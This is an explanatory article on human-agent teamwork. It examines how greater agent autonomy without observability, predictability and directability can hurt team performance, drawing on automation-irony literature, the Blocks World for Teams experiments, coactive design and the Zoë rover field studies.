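# Mixed-initiative human-agent teams: why autonomy can hurt team performance when operators cannot see what the agent is doing

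## What mixed-initiative teams are and why hidden action matters

In a mixed-initiative team, people work with agents, which are software systems or robots that choose and carry out actions toward a goal. Either the people or the agents can start an action, ask a question or take over part of the job. The operator is the person who works with an agent and can direct, correct or stop it. Such a team can perform worse when the operator cannot see what the agent is doing, and the same problem can arise between people who share a household.

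Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat. Ana collects Ben's prescription on her way home but forgets to tell him. Ben leaves work early and drives across town to reach the pharmacy before it closes, then finds that the medicine has already been collected. Ana did the errand correctly, and Ben didn't have to ask her, but he still made an unnecessary trip that a phone call would have prevented.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) made the same claim about machines in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*. Autonomy is how much the agent decides and does without instruction. As it rises, the operator spends less effort instructing and attending to the agent (the management burden). But opacity also tends to rise, meaning that teammates can no longer tell what the agent is doing, why, or what it will do next. They argue that past some point, the added opacity hurts the team more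 than the saved effort helps. The group tested this in a simulated block-moving game with an agent that made no errors. The most autonomous version of the agent needed the least management, but its operators were the least aware of its actions. The differences in finishing time were not statistically significant.

We can expect a turning point because autonomy can save only so much effort, while the harm from opacity can keep growing. An operator who gives one command at the start has almost no effort left to save. The harm depends on how much the agent does out of sight and how much of that affects the operator's own work. Johnson and colleagues limit the claim that autonomy can hurt performance to teams whose designers have neglected the ways members depend on each other. If Ana had sent a text message, for example, her initiative would only have helped.

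### Who starts, and who is in charge

Mixed initiative falls between two simpler arrangements. Under supervisory control, the person divides up the work, assigns tasks to one or more machines and monitors them. Under full delegation, the person hands over the whole job and comes back for the result. In a mixed-initiative team, the person and the agent work in parallel, and the division of labour shifts as they go. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) describes this as a continuing give and take that either side can begin, unlike older schemes, which fixed the division in advance.

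The harm from hidden action depends on the arrangement. If Ben had delegated every errand to Ana, her silence would not have led him to make a wasted trip to the pharmacy, though it might have hidden a mistake, such as the wrong medicine, until too late. Duplicated work and collisions happen only when two parties are both active on the same job.

Initiative is also separate from authority. In the US Army Research Laboratory report *Humans and Autonomy*, Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) treat the agent as a subordinate that can devise its own courses of action, much as a soldier may show initiative under a commander. In one of their examples, missile defence, an operator can override the system until a critical time limit, after which the defences act automatically. The operator has authority until then, but can make little use of it without noticing what is about to happen.

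### Levels of autonomy

Engineers usually describe autonomy with a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank introduced in a 1978 study of remotely operated undersea robots. In the condensed version that most later work uses, the computer offers no help at level 1. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then always tells the person, at level 8 it tells the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

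From level 7 upward, the computer always acts without permission, and the levels differ mostly in how much the computer tells the person about its actions. On this scale, then, high autonomy and hidden action are linked partly by definition. An agent could act entirely on its own and still report every step.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined the scheme by separating four kinds of work: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A system can be highly automated for one kind and much less so for another. They also stressed that automation changes what people do and can impose new demands for coordination, so a designer cannot automate one of a person's tasks and leave the rest of their work unchanged.

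The 2011 article by Johnson and colleagues criticizes the idea of levels more strongly. "Autonomy" covers both self-sufficiency, the ability to do a job without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A machine that can perform every step of a task but waits for a command before each one is self-sufficient but not self-directed, and a single number cannot represent both. Sheridan and Verplank also wrote their table for one elementary decision, but later researchers applied it to entire missions.

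Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich offered a more practical measure called neglect tolerance, which is how long a person can ignore a robot on a given task before it stops being productive. It captures the effort saved well but is a poor guide to team performance, because an agent can be productive on its own task while repeating what its partner has just done. Ana, for example, could have run errands all week without a word from Ben. Barnes and colleagues also object that such figures help to plan an operator's attention only when the demands on it are predictable, which they seldom are in combat.

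### What teammates need from each other

Teammates are interdependent when one's work depends on, or could benefit from, what another does. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes hard interdependence, where one party lacks something it needs to do the job, from soft interdependence, where it could manage alone but would do better with help. A warning, a progress report and an offer to pick up someone's prescription are examples of soft interdependence. A drive for autonomy puts soft interdependence at risk because a designer who makes an agent self-sufficient has removed the hard dependencies, and can easily conclude that the agent has nothing left to communicate.

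Teammates also need common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share and know they share. Klein and colleagues argue in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004) that joint work depends on an often unspoken agreement that every party will help build common ground and repair it when it fails. Ana's silence left a gap in their common ground, and Ben was still acting on the belief that his medicine was behind a counter.

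Common ground is a property of the team. The corresponding state in one person's head is situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Ben might perceive that Ana's car is gone, understand that she is at the pharmacy, and anticipate that the medicine will be home by six. He can skip the drive only if he reaches the third level. A display that shows only an agent's position can leave an operator at the first level, guessing why the agent is there and what it will do next.

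Johnson and colleagues (2014) name three properties an agent needs for teamwork. Observability means that the agent makes the relevant parts of its status, and of its knowledge of the task and surroundings, available to others in a form they can interpret. Predictability means that others can rely on its actions when they plan their own. Directability means that others can influence what it does, whether by command or suggestion, and in a team the agent should be able to influence them too.

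An agent can have any one of these without the others, as three versions of Ana show:

- Ana shares her phone's location but wanders at whim and ignores messages. Ben can observe her movements. He cannot foresee or change them.
- Ana visits the pharmacy every Thursday at five and leaves her phone at home. Ben can plan around her perfectly well, although he can neither see nor reach her.
- Ana does whatever Ben asks the moment he rings, never says what she is up to, and between calls follows her own fancy. He can direct her and that is all.

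Transparency, the usual remedy for opacity, is information that tells the operator what the agent is doing, why, and what it expects to result. Army researchers later built a three-level model along similar lines. Transparency can provide observability and a good deal of predictability, but not directability, so an operator may see clearly what an agent is doing and still be unable to correct it. Johnson and colleagues advise designers to provide enough of each property to support the work, since too much information can also cause problems.

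### Two older arguments: Bainbridge and Norman

People worried about hidden automation decades before robot teammates existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote mainly about process plants, where a computer runs normal operations and a person stands by for trouble. She observed that designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, yet leave that same operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are an arbitrary collection and include the hardest parts of the job.

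The operator is also out of practice at those moments. A skilled operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a rusty one overshoots and sends it into oscillation. Knowledge also fades without use. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who takes over suddenly from a computer has to act with almost no information about its current state.

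Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention to a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Her closing irony on training is that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in human practice. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. A practitioner's essay, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies the argument to AI agents that do office work while a person monitors them.

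Norman's *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), written for a Royal Society meeting and published in 1990, accepted most of this diagnosis but drew a different conclusion. Norman started from aviation incidents. In 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power, and the autopilot compensated without alerting the crew. When the autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. In another incident, described in a 1987 report, an autopilot compensated for a growing fuel imbalance, again without alerting the crew. The second officer remarked on an odd gauge reading, the captain then noticed that the control wheel was turned to one side, and the crew found a massive leak.

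Norman then proposed a thought experiment in which the captain hands control to a first officer who flies by hand. To the captain, this is also automation, since someone else is flying. But a first officer who had to keep correcting would probably say so, and everyone would start looking for the cause. Because the two cases differ in this running commentary, Norman blamed poor feedback rather than too much automation. Designers understandably omit feedback, since the machine works without it.

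Norman's strongest evidence involves no automation. A commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer made most of the required callouts and got no reply, but this captain hardly ever replied, so his silence was not a sign that anything was wrong. Since the same breakdown can happen between two humans, automation cannot be the whole explanation. Norman's three incidents and thought experiment show that silence can be dangerous, but not how often better feedback would have prevented an accident. He also conceded that nobody yet knew how to provide that feedback without irritating the crew.

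The two arguments differ on the remedy. If Norman is right, a better account of what the machine is doing should help a lot. Bainbridge gives reasons to doubt this. Operators will not keep watching a display of something that almost never fails, and checking adds work. She cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's as well. Norman later moved partway toward her view in an essay on automated cars, where he restated his old argument as a warning that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because its supervisors become complacent, meaning they check less than the error rate and the stakes warrant.

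People who have stopped controlling a system by hand struggle to take over when the automation fails, which human-factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied it by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, and then having the program fail. Low situation awareness went with slower decisions after the failure, and the amount of control people had kept made a major difference. They concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing of information. A better screen may therefore not be enough, because people can be shown a lot of information and still take it in passively.

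### Four explanations for a poor result

When a team does badly with a more autonomous agent, opacity is only one suspect.

The operator may have been unable to see what mattered. If so, showing the operator that information should help, without changing the agent or the operator's training.

The operator may also have had the information but stopped looking at it or lost the skill to use it. Displaying more information will then do little, and practice or a more active role should help more. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) belongs to a line of research that tried to give operators a more active role through intermediate levels of automation.

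A third possibility is that the operator saw the problem but could not redirect the agent. The obstacle may be technical, such as a missing stop command, or social. The Cape Cod first officer had noticed that the approach was too low, but the captain was also president of the airline and had just hired him. In a United Airlines simulator study where captains pretended to be incapacitated, first officers were very reluctant to take control, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

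Finally, the agent may not have been good enough. Norman said that the automation of his day was "not powerful enough" and that it could take over normal flying but not handle every abnormality. If this is the cause, a more competent agent would remove the harm even while staying just as silent. To exclude this explanation, Johnson and colleagues programmed the agent in their block-moving game to make no mistakes, but researchers studying accidents in the field cannot control the agent's competence this way.

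These explanations can be true at the same time, and it is hard to separate failing to see from failing to look. In the fuel-leak incident, the control wheel turned in full view of three people. Norman wrote that the information was technically available and also that the crew lacked feedback. Both can be true because a trained person doing normal cockpit work may not notice the wheel. Norman took part in an informal re-creation of the incident in a NASA flight simulator, where the second officer missed the wheel despite having read the accident report beforehand.

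## Blocks World for Teams: a faultless agent that got in the way

In 2012, Johnson and colleagues used a block-moving game called Blocks World for Teams. Nine rooms contain a random assortment of coloured blocks, and the team must deliver blocks to a drop zone in a specified sequence of colours. A person and a software agent each move an avatar around the map. They cannot see each other, and each sees only the blocks in its current room.

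Either player could finish the job alone, so the interdependence is almost entirely soft. But they work from the same list of colours, and one player can block a doorway the other wants to use.

The group recruited 24 students at Delft University of Technology and trained them until they could play a simplified version well. Each student then played one game at each of four levels of autonomy. Afterwards, they ranked the levels by how demanding the agent was to work with, how aware they felt of its current and future actions, and how much they would like to play with it again.

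### What the agent decided at each level

Apart from moving and lifting, a player mainly decides whether to look for a block or deliver one, and which room to look in. Levels 3 and 4 each gave the agent one of these two decisions.

| Level | Typical command | Operator decides | Agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Go to this room", then "enter" | Everything | Nothing |
| 2 | "Go to and enter this room" | Everything | Nothing, but it combines several moves |
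| 3 | "Find orange" or "deliver orange" | Which colour, and whether to find or deliver it | Which room to search |
| 4 | "Achieve the goal", given once | Nothing on the agent's behalf | Everything |

At level 1 the operator was in effect steering two avatars by hand. Level 2 required fewer commands but still left every decision to the operator. *RT4T*, a 2015 account of the same experiment by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, points out that level 3 already made the agent more opaque in two ways. The operator no longer knew which room the agent had chosen, and the agent chose without the information the operator would have used. It could go off to search a room the operator had just left.

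The agent remembered every room and block it had seen and made no mistakes. Johnson and colleagues wanted to exclude cases where people trust a machine with more than it can do or micromanage a capable one. To prevent micromanagement, each autonomy level offered only the highest-level commands the agent could handle. Only the operator's burden and the agent's opacity should then have varied between levels.

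They also had the agent report only that it had completed an assigned task, not what it had seen, where it was going or which block it was carrying. At level 4 the assigned task is the whole game, so the report would come when there was nothing left to coordinate. They conceded that so little communication might seem extreme in a game with such obvious coordination needs, but argued that many real systems are just as opaque.

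### The burden-and-opacity curve

Before running the experiment, the group sketched two curves showing burden falling and opacity rising as autonomy increases. If *B(a)* is the difficulty of managing an agent with autonomy *a*, and *O(a)* is the difficulty caused by not knowing what it is doing, the team's total difficulty is *B(a) + O(a)*. The turning point comes where *B* falls as fast as *O* rises.

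There may be no turning point. If the operator and the agent have separate jobs, *O(a)* stays close to zero and the most autonomous agent is the best one. A good status message should also flatten *O(a)*, which moves the turning point to a higher level of autonomy or removes it. The group's sketch had no units, and they predicted only that level 4 would not give the best performance. Their measurements could not locate the turning point directly either, because participants ranked burden and awareness separately and the two ranks cannot be added. The evidence for a turning point has to come from team performance.

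### What the players did and felt

Both curves went the way the group expected, and participants also gave the agent fewer commands as autonomy rose. The group checked the rankings with a Friedman test, which measures whether people agree on an order more than they would by chance. With four levels and 24 participants, a result above 7.8 is statistically significant at the 5% level, and complete agreement would give 72. Burden scored 34.2 and opacity 49.7, so participants agreed more about losing track of the agent than about the effort it saved them. However, they ranked opacity from memory after four games, and nobody paused a game to check what they knew at the time.

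The agent's idle time fell sharply from level 1 to level 4 because it no longer had to wait for commands, while the operator's idle time fell only slightly. But teams entered about the same number of rooms and delivered about the same number of boxes at every level, so keeping the agent busy did not make the team more productive.

The errors were concentrated at level 4. No colour appeared twice on a team's list, so when both players held the same colour, one was wasting effort. This happened almost only at level 4. The agent also blocked the operator from entering a room far more often at that level. Johnson and colleagues treat blocking as an indirect sign of bad coordination, because waiting outside a door is sometimes the quickest option.

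Players could also lose a box by dropping it in a hallway or delivering it out of order. The humans lost ten boxes in 96 games, five of them at level 4 and three at level 1. The researchers attribute the losses to workload at level 1 and to opacity at level 4, which participants had ranked as the least demanding level. This explanation is reasonable, but it rests on very few boxes. If ten losses fell at random across four levels, level 4 would get five or more about 8% of the time.

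When asked which team had performed best, 63% of participants chose level 3 and only 17% chose level 4. They also preferred level 3 for another game, and gave reasons such as "predictable" and "automatic, but still have control". Other reasons were that the level 3 agent was the "cleverest" and that its burden on them was low, although the level 4 agent could do more by itself and demanded less. Perhaps wondering what a silent agent was doing added to the burden of level 4.

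### One duplicated delivery

An invented example that follows the game's rules shows how a faultless agent can waste its partner's time. At level 4, the team needs an orange block next, then a green one. The agent has seen an orange block in room A1, and the operator has seen another in room C3.

1. The agent enters A1 and picks up the orange block. It reports nothing, because it has not completed its task.
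2. A few seconds later, the operator picks up the orange block in C3. Both players are now carrying orange.
3. The agent reaches the drop zone first and delivers its block. The display shows that the team now needs green.
4. The operator is halfway down the hall with a block that nobody needs. If she drops it in the hall or the drop zone, it disappears from the game and counts as lost.
5. She walks to a room, puts the block down and only then starts looking for green.

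If the agent had sent "I picked up an orange block" at step 1, the operator would have left her orange block alone and gone to look for green at once. The update at step 3 is accurate but comes too late. An even earlier message, "I am going to room A1 to deliver an orange block", could also have saved her the walk to C3. Alternatively, the operator could have claimed orange so that the agent would move on to green, but this agent could not take such a claim into account.

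Better judgement by the agent would not have helped. Johnson and colleagues modelled its routine on the most common human strategy so that people would find it predictable. But two players with the same list and the same habits will often choose the same next step, so they duplicate each other's work even when neither makes a mistake.

### How far the results support the claim

Average finishing times improved with autonomy up to a point and then got worse, as the group had predicted. But the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20), so the experiment did not show that level 4 slowed teams down. If the levels made no difference, chance would still produce gaps at least this large about one time in five.

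The group adds that level 4 was not the fastest for 83% of participants. This is weak evidence against level 4. If all four levels were equally good, any given one would fail to be the fastest for 75% of people, or 18 out of 24. The actual number was 20, and chance alone would produce 20 or more about a quarter of the time.

Johnson and colleagues attribute the non-significant result for finishing times to noise. Times varied by about 160 seconds from run to run, while a mistake such as a duplicated errand might add only 30. They are probably right, but that means the study was too small to settle the question. If 160 seconds is the standard deviation and a person's runs are independent, reliably detecting a 30-second difference between two levels would take roughly 450 participants. The non-significant result is therefore weak evidence against the claim, and the rise and fall in the average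 times is weak evidence for it. In their 2015 account, they still list time among the measures on which performance began to decline.

The errors are better evidence that something went wrong at level 4, but opacity may not have caused them. At the first three levels, the operator chose the colours for both players, so the two could hold the same colour only if she sent the agent after a block she was also collecting. At level 4, each player chose independently. The change from level 3 to level 4 therefore took the agent's choice of colour away from the operator, hid the result from her and removed the commands she could have used to correct it. Any of these changes could have caused the duplicated work.

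The experiment needed another condition, in which a level 4 agent announced its choices, to separate the effects of opacity from those of a lack of control. If the duplicated work had disappeared, opacity would have been the likely cause. If it had continued because the operator could see the agent taking her block but couldn't stop it, the cause would have been a lack of control. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that greater autonomy "no doubt also affects predictability, directability, and other challenges" and called the study an initial, limited evaluation.

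### Studies that let teammates talk

Johnson and colleagues also had twelve people play the game in all-human teams of two to eight, and let them talk freely. About 60% of their communication was news about the world ("there's a red block in that room") and progress updates, none of which they needed to finish the game. When the order of the colours was simple, people mostly talked about where the blocks were and who should do what. As the order became more complex and the players more interdependent, they mostly gave progress updates. The silent agent had left out the information that human teammates volunteered most, though how often people shared it does not prove that it helped.

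Singh, Sonenberg and Miller later studied which information was worth sharing in teams made up entirely of software agents. In *Communication and Shared Mental Models for Teams*, they found that sharing intentions helped most when the agents were highly interdependent, while sharing knowledge of the world contributed more when they were not. The duplicated delivery suggests why, since a player who knows where the orange blocks are can search faster but may not know that someone else is already fetching one.

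In *Communication in Human-Agent Teams for Tasks with Joint Action*, Li, Sun and Miller (2016) made the players more dependent on each other by adding heavy blue blocks, which a player could carry out of a room only if a teammate held the door. They first ran 360 games with pairs of software agents. Sharing goals saved much more time than sharing what the agents had seen, mainly because it prevented redundant work. When agents didn't share goals, they did not learn that a teammate had dealt with a block until it reached the drop zone.

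Li and colleagues then had 12 people play a similar game with software teammates and tested three levels of messaging. People took 4.9 minutes on average when they got every message, 4.7 when they heard only about deliveries, and 4.4 when they got only the messages that should change their own goals. Only the difference between 4.9 and 4.4 minutes was statistically significant. The study therefore gives some evidence that too many messages slow people down, but it does not establish that messages chosen for their effect on people's goals work better than delivery messages alone.

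Explaining the agent's actions made no difference to teams' speed in an earlier experiment with 16 people. In *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) compared two versions of an agent. Both reported what they saw and did, but one also gave the goal behind each action, for instance that it was going to a room to search for an orange block. Teams took 596 seconds on average with the explanations and 593 without. Participants nevertheless felt they had a better idea of what the agent was doing when it explained its actions, rating this 6.1 out of 7 with explanations and 5.1 without.

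Harbers and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lack of effect on speed. Reading the extra text may have taken as much time as it saved. The task may have been so simple that players could usually guess the agent's goal from its action, and luck in finding blocks may have outweighed any benefit. Even the plainer agent announced that it had picked up a block, so the study did not compare communication with silence. That agent also moved on to the next block if the player claimed one.

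One of their incidental findings casts doubt on the votes for level 3 in the earlier experiment. When the agent explained itself, participants' ratings of the team's performance were negatively correlated with its actual performance. People who say that a team performed best may instead be reporting how comfortable it felt.

Ten years later, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022) came closest to testing the missing condition in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*. They built a rescue game similar to Blocks World, with injured victims instead of blocks. Each of 72 participants worked with one of four versions of a robot. The first was silent except when it needed help. The second reported what it was doing and what it had found, and the third also gave its reasons. The fourth gave a reason only the first time and cut back its messages when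 time was short. All four followed the same rules of behavior and differed only in the information they gave.

Each participant played the game twice. In one version, the human and the robot had separate lists of victims. In the other, they shared a list, and the robot needed help to carry some victims and identify others. Verhagen and colleagues paused the games to ask questions about the robot, which tests awareness better than a survey afterwards. With separate lists, participants with the silent robot answered 18% of the questions correctly, compared with 42% to 47% for the other three groups. With a shared list, the silent group scored 56%, and only the group whose robot always gave reasons did significantly better, at 71%.

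Participants also trusted and understood the robot more when it talked, but talking had no statistically significant effect on team performance, a score that combined speed, correct order and victims rescued. Teams with the silent robot still had the lowest average rank in both versions of the game. Participants who knew more about the robot tended to be in better-performing teams, especially when the list was shared. This is a correlation, and people in smoothly running teams may have had more attention to spare for the robot.

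These results make it likely that messages reduce opacity, but there is less evidence that they improve performance, at least in games this simple. The later experiments may understate the harm from opacity, because their agents were less isolated than the one from 2012. Even the silent rescue robot received messages from its partner and left a victim alone if the partner had claimed it, which would have prevented many duplicated deliveries.

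### Coactive design: working out what teammates need to share

The group's own remedy is a design method called coactive design. Its central tool is a table, the interdependence analysis, which Johnson and colleagues set out in 2014. Designers use it before deciding how autonomous the agent should be in each part of the job:

1. Break the job into subtasks and list the knowledge, skills and abilities that each one requires.
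2. For each subtask, name a possible performer and the teammates who might support it. Then swap the roles and repeat.
3. Rate the performer. Green means that it can do the subtask, yellow that it is not fully reliable, orange that it has some of the ability but not enough, and red that it has none.
4. Rate each supporter. Here red means that no help is possible and orange that the performer cannot manage without it. Yellow means that help would improve reliability, and green that it would improve efficiency.
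5. Choose which of these relationships to support, and work out what each party must be able to see, predict and direct for the help to work.
6. Build something that meets those needs, then check whether it has disrupted any of the other relationships.

Step 4 is where the method departs most from ordinary automation. A designer who looks only at the performer will stop once every subtask is green. The 2012 agent would have passed that check easily, but an analysis of its game would also include the ways its partner could help:

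| Subtask | Can the agent do it alone? | How could the operator help? | What would they need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the next colour | Yes | Claim a colour for herself | To see the agent's choice before it moves, and a way to make the claim |
| Choose a room to search | Yes | Pass on what she has found | A shared record of searched rooms |
| Enter a room | Yes, if it is free | Wait, or leave sooner | Notice of who is inside and who is coming |

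An agent that can finish the game alone needs none of the entries in the last column, so a designer could easily leave them all out.

An earlier system by the roboticist Terrence Fong shows how the fifth step works. The robot could steer around obstacles but sometimes misjudged whether it could drive through one. A person could make that judgement, but only if the robot showed them the obstacle. The robot also had to ask dependably before going ahead, and to act on the person's answer. Fong met all three needs with a handheld screen that showed a picture and a yes-or-no question.

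Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot, and one task was to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn on a valve. The team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, where several of the authors work, first tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful attempt and playing it back. This failed repeatedly. The robot could not check its grip, and the playback gave the operator no chance to check it either.

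The team then had the script run one step at a time and display each action before the robot took it. The operator could now see a bad grasp coming but could only abort and record a new script. Playback became dependable enough to use only after the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

In the contest, the team ran 50 scripts over five attempts at the hose task, and the operator intervened in half of the scripts. Eight scripts still failed, but the team recovered each time. It won the contest with 52 of a possible 60 points, ahead of a runner-up with 39, even though its robot fell over 12 times. The win is encouraging, but we can't tell how much of the margin came from coactive design, because the teams wrote their own software and this one had also put a lot of work into making its robot walk reliably.

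## The Zoë rover: from asking what it did to asking why

Unlike the operators in the DARPA contest, the scientists who worked with Zoë, a four-wheeled, solar-powered rover in Chile's Atacama Desert, could not stop their robot between steps. They were in Pittsburgh, where they sent one plan a day and saw the results only after the rover had finished. Their NASA-funded project, Life in the Atacama, was both a rehearsal for exploring Mars and a real search for life in the desert.

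*Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction* (Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, 2007) is based on observations of the project over two field seasons, in 2004 and 2005. One observer sat with the biologists and geologists in Pittsburgh while one or two others followed the engineers and the rover in Chile. The observers limited contact with each other so that each would see events as the local group did. They logged 872 hours in total. Stubbs's doctoral thesis, *Robot-Proxy Grounding* (2008), describes what they saw in detail.

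The scientists never commanded Zoë directly. The engineers in the desert interpreted each plan, gave the rover its commands, packaged the data and sent it back. The scientists' confusion about "the rover" was therefore often about both the rover and the engineers.

### How the rover became more autonomous

Stubbs divides autonomy into sensing, planning and acting, condensing the four kinds of work that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished. Zoë gained some autonomy in all three between the seasons, and more when the team switched on a "science autonomy" system for parts of 2005.

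| | 2004 | 2005, regular operations | 2005, science autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Detected obstacles and some of its own failures | Detected obstacles well enough to drive around them | Also checked its own images for signs of life |
| Planning | Did basic scheduling of measurements | Also planned paths around obstacles | Also decided whether a spot deserved more measurements |
| Acting | Often needed engineers to drive it and run its instruments | Drove itself between places the scientists chose | Also took extra measurements without a specific command |

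The system was meant to make good use of a narrow data link. Smith, Thompson and colleagues (2007) explain in *Life in the Atacama* that by analysing its own data, a rover can choose which measurements are worth collecting and sending. While driving between sites, Zoë would stop, wet the ground and take a fluorescence image that could show only chlorophyll. If that image showed evidence of life, the rover could follow up with a full set of images, using dyes that also reveal molecules such as DNA and protein.

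### Counting the misunderstandings

The researchers marked every error and miscommunication in their field notes and in the teams' emails, slides and plans. They then asked whether the scientists and the rover had lacked common ground and, if so, what kind of shared knowledge was missing. They found 57 common-ground problems in 2004 and 91 in 2005.

The 2004 count covers two weeks of operations and the 2005 count covers 23 days, so the rate of misunderstandings was about four a day in both seasons. Greater autonomy did not make them noticeably rarer or more common.

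Stubbs's thesis counts 213 instances of problems in 2005, of which 120 involved common ground. In 63 of these, only the scientists were missing information, for example about where the rover was or what it could do. In another 45, the rover or the engineers were missing information, most often about what the scientists meant by a plan. In the remaining 12, both sides were missing information. The 63 instances on the scientists' side make up less than a third of all the problems, although this kind of study is usually cited for people being unable to tell what a robot is doing. Another 56 instances involved faulty data, which Stubbs does not count as a failure of common ground.

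### A glowing image and some missing ones

The kind of question the scientists asked did change with autonomy. One day in 2004 they received a fluorescence image in which nearly half the field of view seemed to glow. This could have meant life, a broken camera, or something nobody had thought of. The team spent most of a day investigating before they concluded that sunlight had caused the glow.

The scientists had the image but did not know the conditions under which the rover took it. Anyone standing next to the rover could probably have settled the matter quickly. Stubbs attributes most of the 2004 problems to this kind of missing context.

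The follow-up images of 2005 puzzled the team in a different way. Late on the first evening, a scientist looking at a chlorophyll image asked why the rover had not taken a full set at that spot. An engineer agreed that it should have. Over an hour later, the engineer explained that the software rounded fractional distances up, and that its designers had expected drives much longer than the 180-metre stretches the scientists were using.

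The scientists discussed missing follow-ups again on days 2, 3, 4 and 15. They checked how strong the chlorophyll signal had been and what time of day each image was taken, in case sunlight had interfered. On day 15, one of them suggested that the rover was comparing the signal before and after some step, but an engineer replied that it used the raw values. The discussion ended with the missing follow-ups still unexplained.

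This time the scientists knew exactly what the rover had and had not done. Standing next to it would not have told them why, because a decision rule can't be seen from outside. Among the 148 common-ground problems from both seasons, Stubbs looked at those that involved autonomy and were caused mainly by missing context or missing reasons. As autonomy rose, the main cause shifted almost entirely from missing context to missing reasons.

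The division is less clear than it sounds, though. The engineers in Chile knew that water on the rocks and sunlight under the rover sometimes disrupted the follow-up system, and the scientists did not. The reason for a decision includes both the rule the rover applied and the readings it applied the rule to, and the scientists were missing some of each.

### Why the daily report was not enough

After the trouble in 2004, the engineers began sending the scientists a daily "robot report". It listed the actions the rover had carried out, which of them had succeeded, which instruments had failed, and other details of the day.

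The robot report helped with questions of fact, such as how far Zoë had driven. The scientists had conflicting figures from the planning software, the written plan and the rover's own two estimates, any of which could differ from the true distance. They treated the figure in the robot report as definitive.

The scientists also used the report to work out why some photographs showed the wrong patch of ground. After each fluorescence image, the rover backed up half a metre and ploughed a mark in the soil, so a photograph meant to show the area around the imaged spot could miss it. On day 4, before they had fully understood this, the scientists shortened the drive before the photograph from 1.5 metres to 1 metre. By day 11 they had realised that 1.5 metres was right.

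The report did not explain the rover's choices. When the scientists read that the rover had taken no follow-up, they couldn't decide what to do next because they didn't know the reason. Similarly, if Ana comes home without Ben's medicine and says only, "I didn't pick it up," Ben can't decide what to do until he learns whether the pharmacy had closed or the prescription had expired.

Problems with missing reasons generally took more days to resolve than problems with missing context. The follow-ups suggest why. A single fact, such as the angle of the sun, can settle what an image shows, but a rover may skip one follow-up because of rounding and the next because of a wet rock, so the explanation for one may not apply to the other. The scientists also had to get the rules from an engineer, who knew how the software worked in general but not always what had happened in a particular case.

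### A stand-in for the rover

Stubbs's remedy was a robot proxy, a program that takes the rover's place while the scientists write their plan. Mistakes are expensive once the rover has the plan, because they can waste a day of its work, but an extra hour of planning in the evening costs little. The proxy therefore does its checking before anything is sent:

1. The scientist proposes an action, such as taking an image at a certain spot.
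2. The proxy compares it with a model of the rover and with the scientist's stated goals.
3. If the action fits, the proxy accepts it. If not, it reports the problem and asks for a change.
4. The scientist can ask for more detail, then revises the action, and the check runs again.

The same exchange takes place for all the actions at one stop and then for the whole plan.

The proxy includes stated goals because the rover's engineers had also lacked the scientists' reasons. On day 4 of the 2005 season, the scientists devised a standard set of measurements that was useful only if complete. On day 17, the engineers argued over whether to do half of it. One recalled reading that half the set was worthless but wasn't sure where, and the engineer in charge of the decision went ahead anyway. The scientists threw out the result as invalid. The proxy would have let the scientists mark the set as all-or-nothing.

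Stubbs, Wettergreen and Nourbakhsh (2008), in *Using a Robot Proxy to Create Common Ground in Exploration Tasks*, tested an early version. The 36 participants, students and staff with a computing background, used a simulated rover to scrape dirt off three pieces of a stone tablet and read the message on them. For each piece they chose from five plans, only one of which would uncover it completely. They had up to three attempts, with a new set of five plans each time. Half of the participants could also ask for feedback before sending a plan, in the form of a scale drawing that showed the rover, the piece and the area the rover's instrument would cover.

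Participants with the proxy sent a correct plan in 91% of trials, compared with 59% for the others. They also needed fewer attempts, felt more effective, and felt more like they were collaborating with the system. The effect is large, but the comparison group had very little information. Someone picking plans at random would succeed about 49% of the time if they used all three attempts.

Stubbs and colleagues also credit the proxy with giving people a more accurate understanding of the robot, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants with the proxy scored 54% on a quiz about the robot's abilities and those without it scored 45%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

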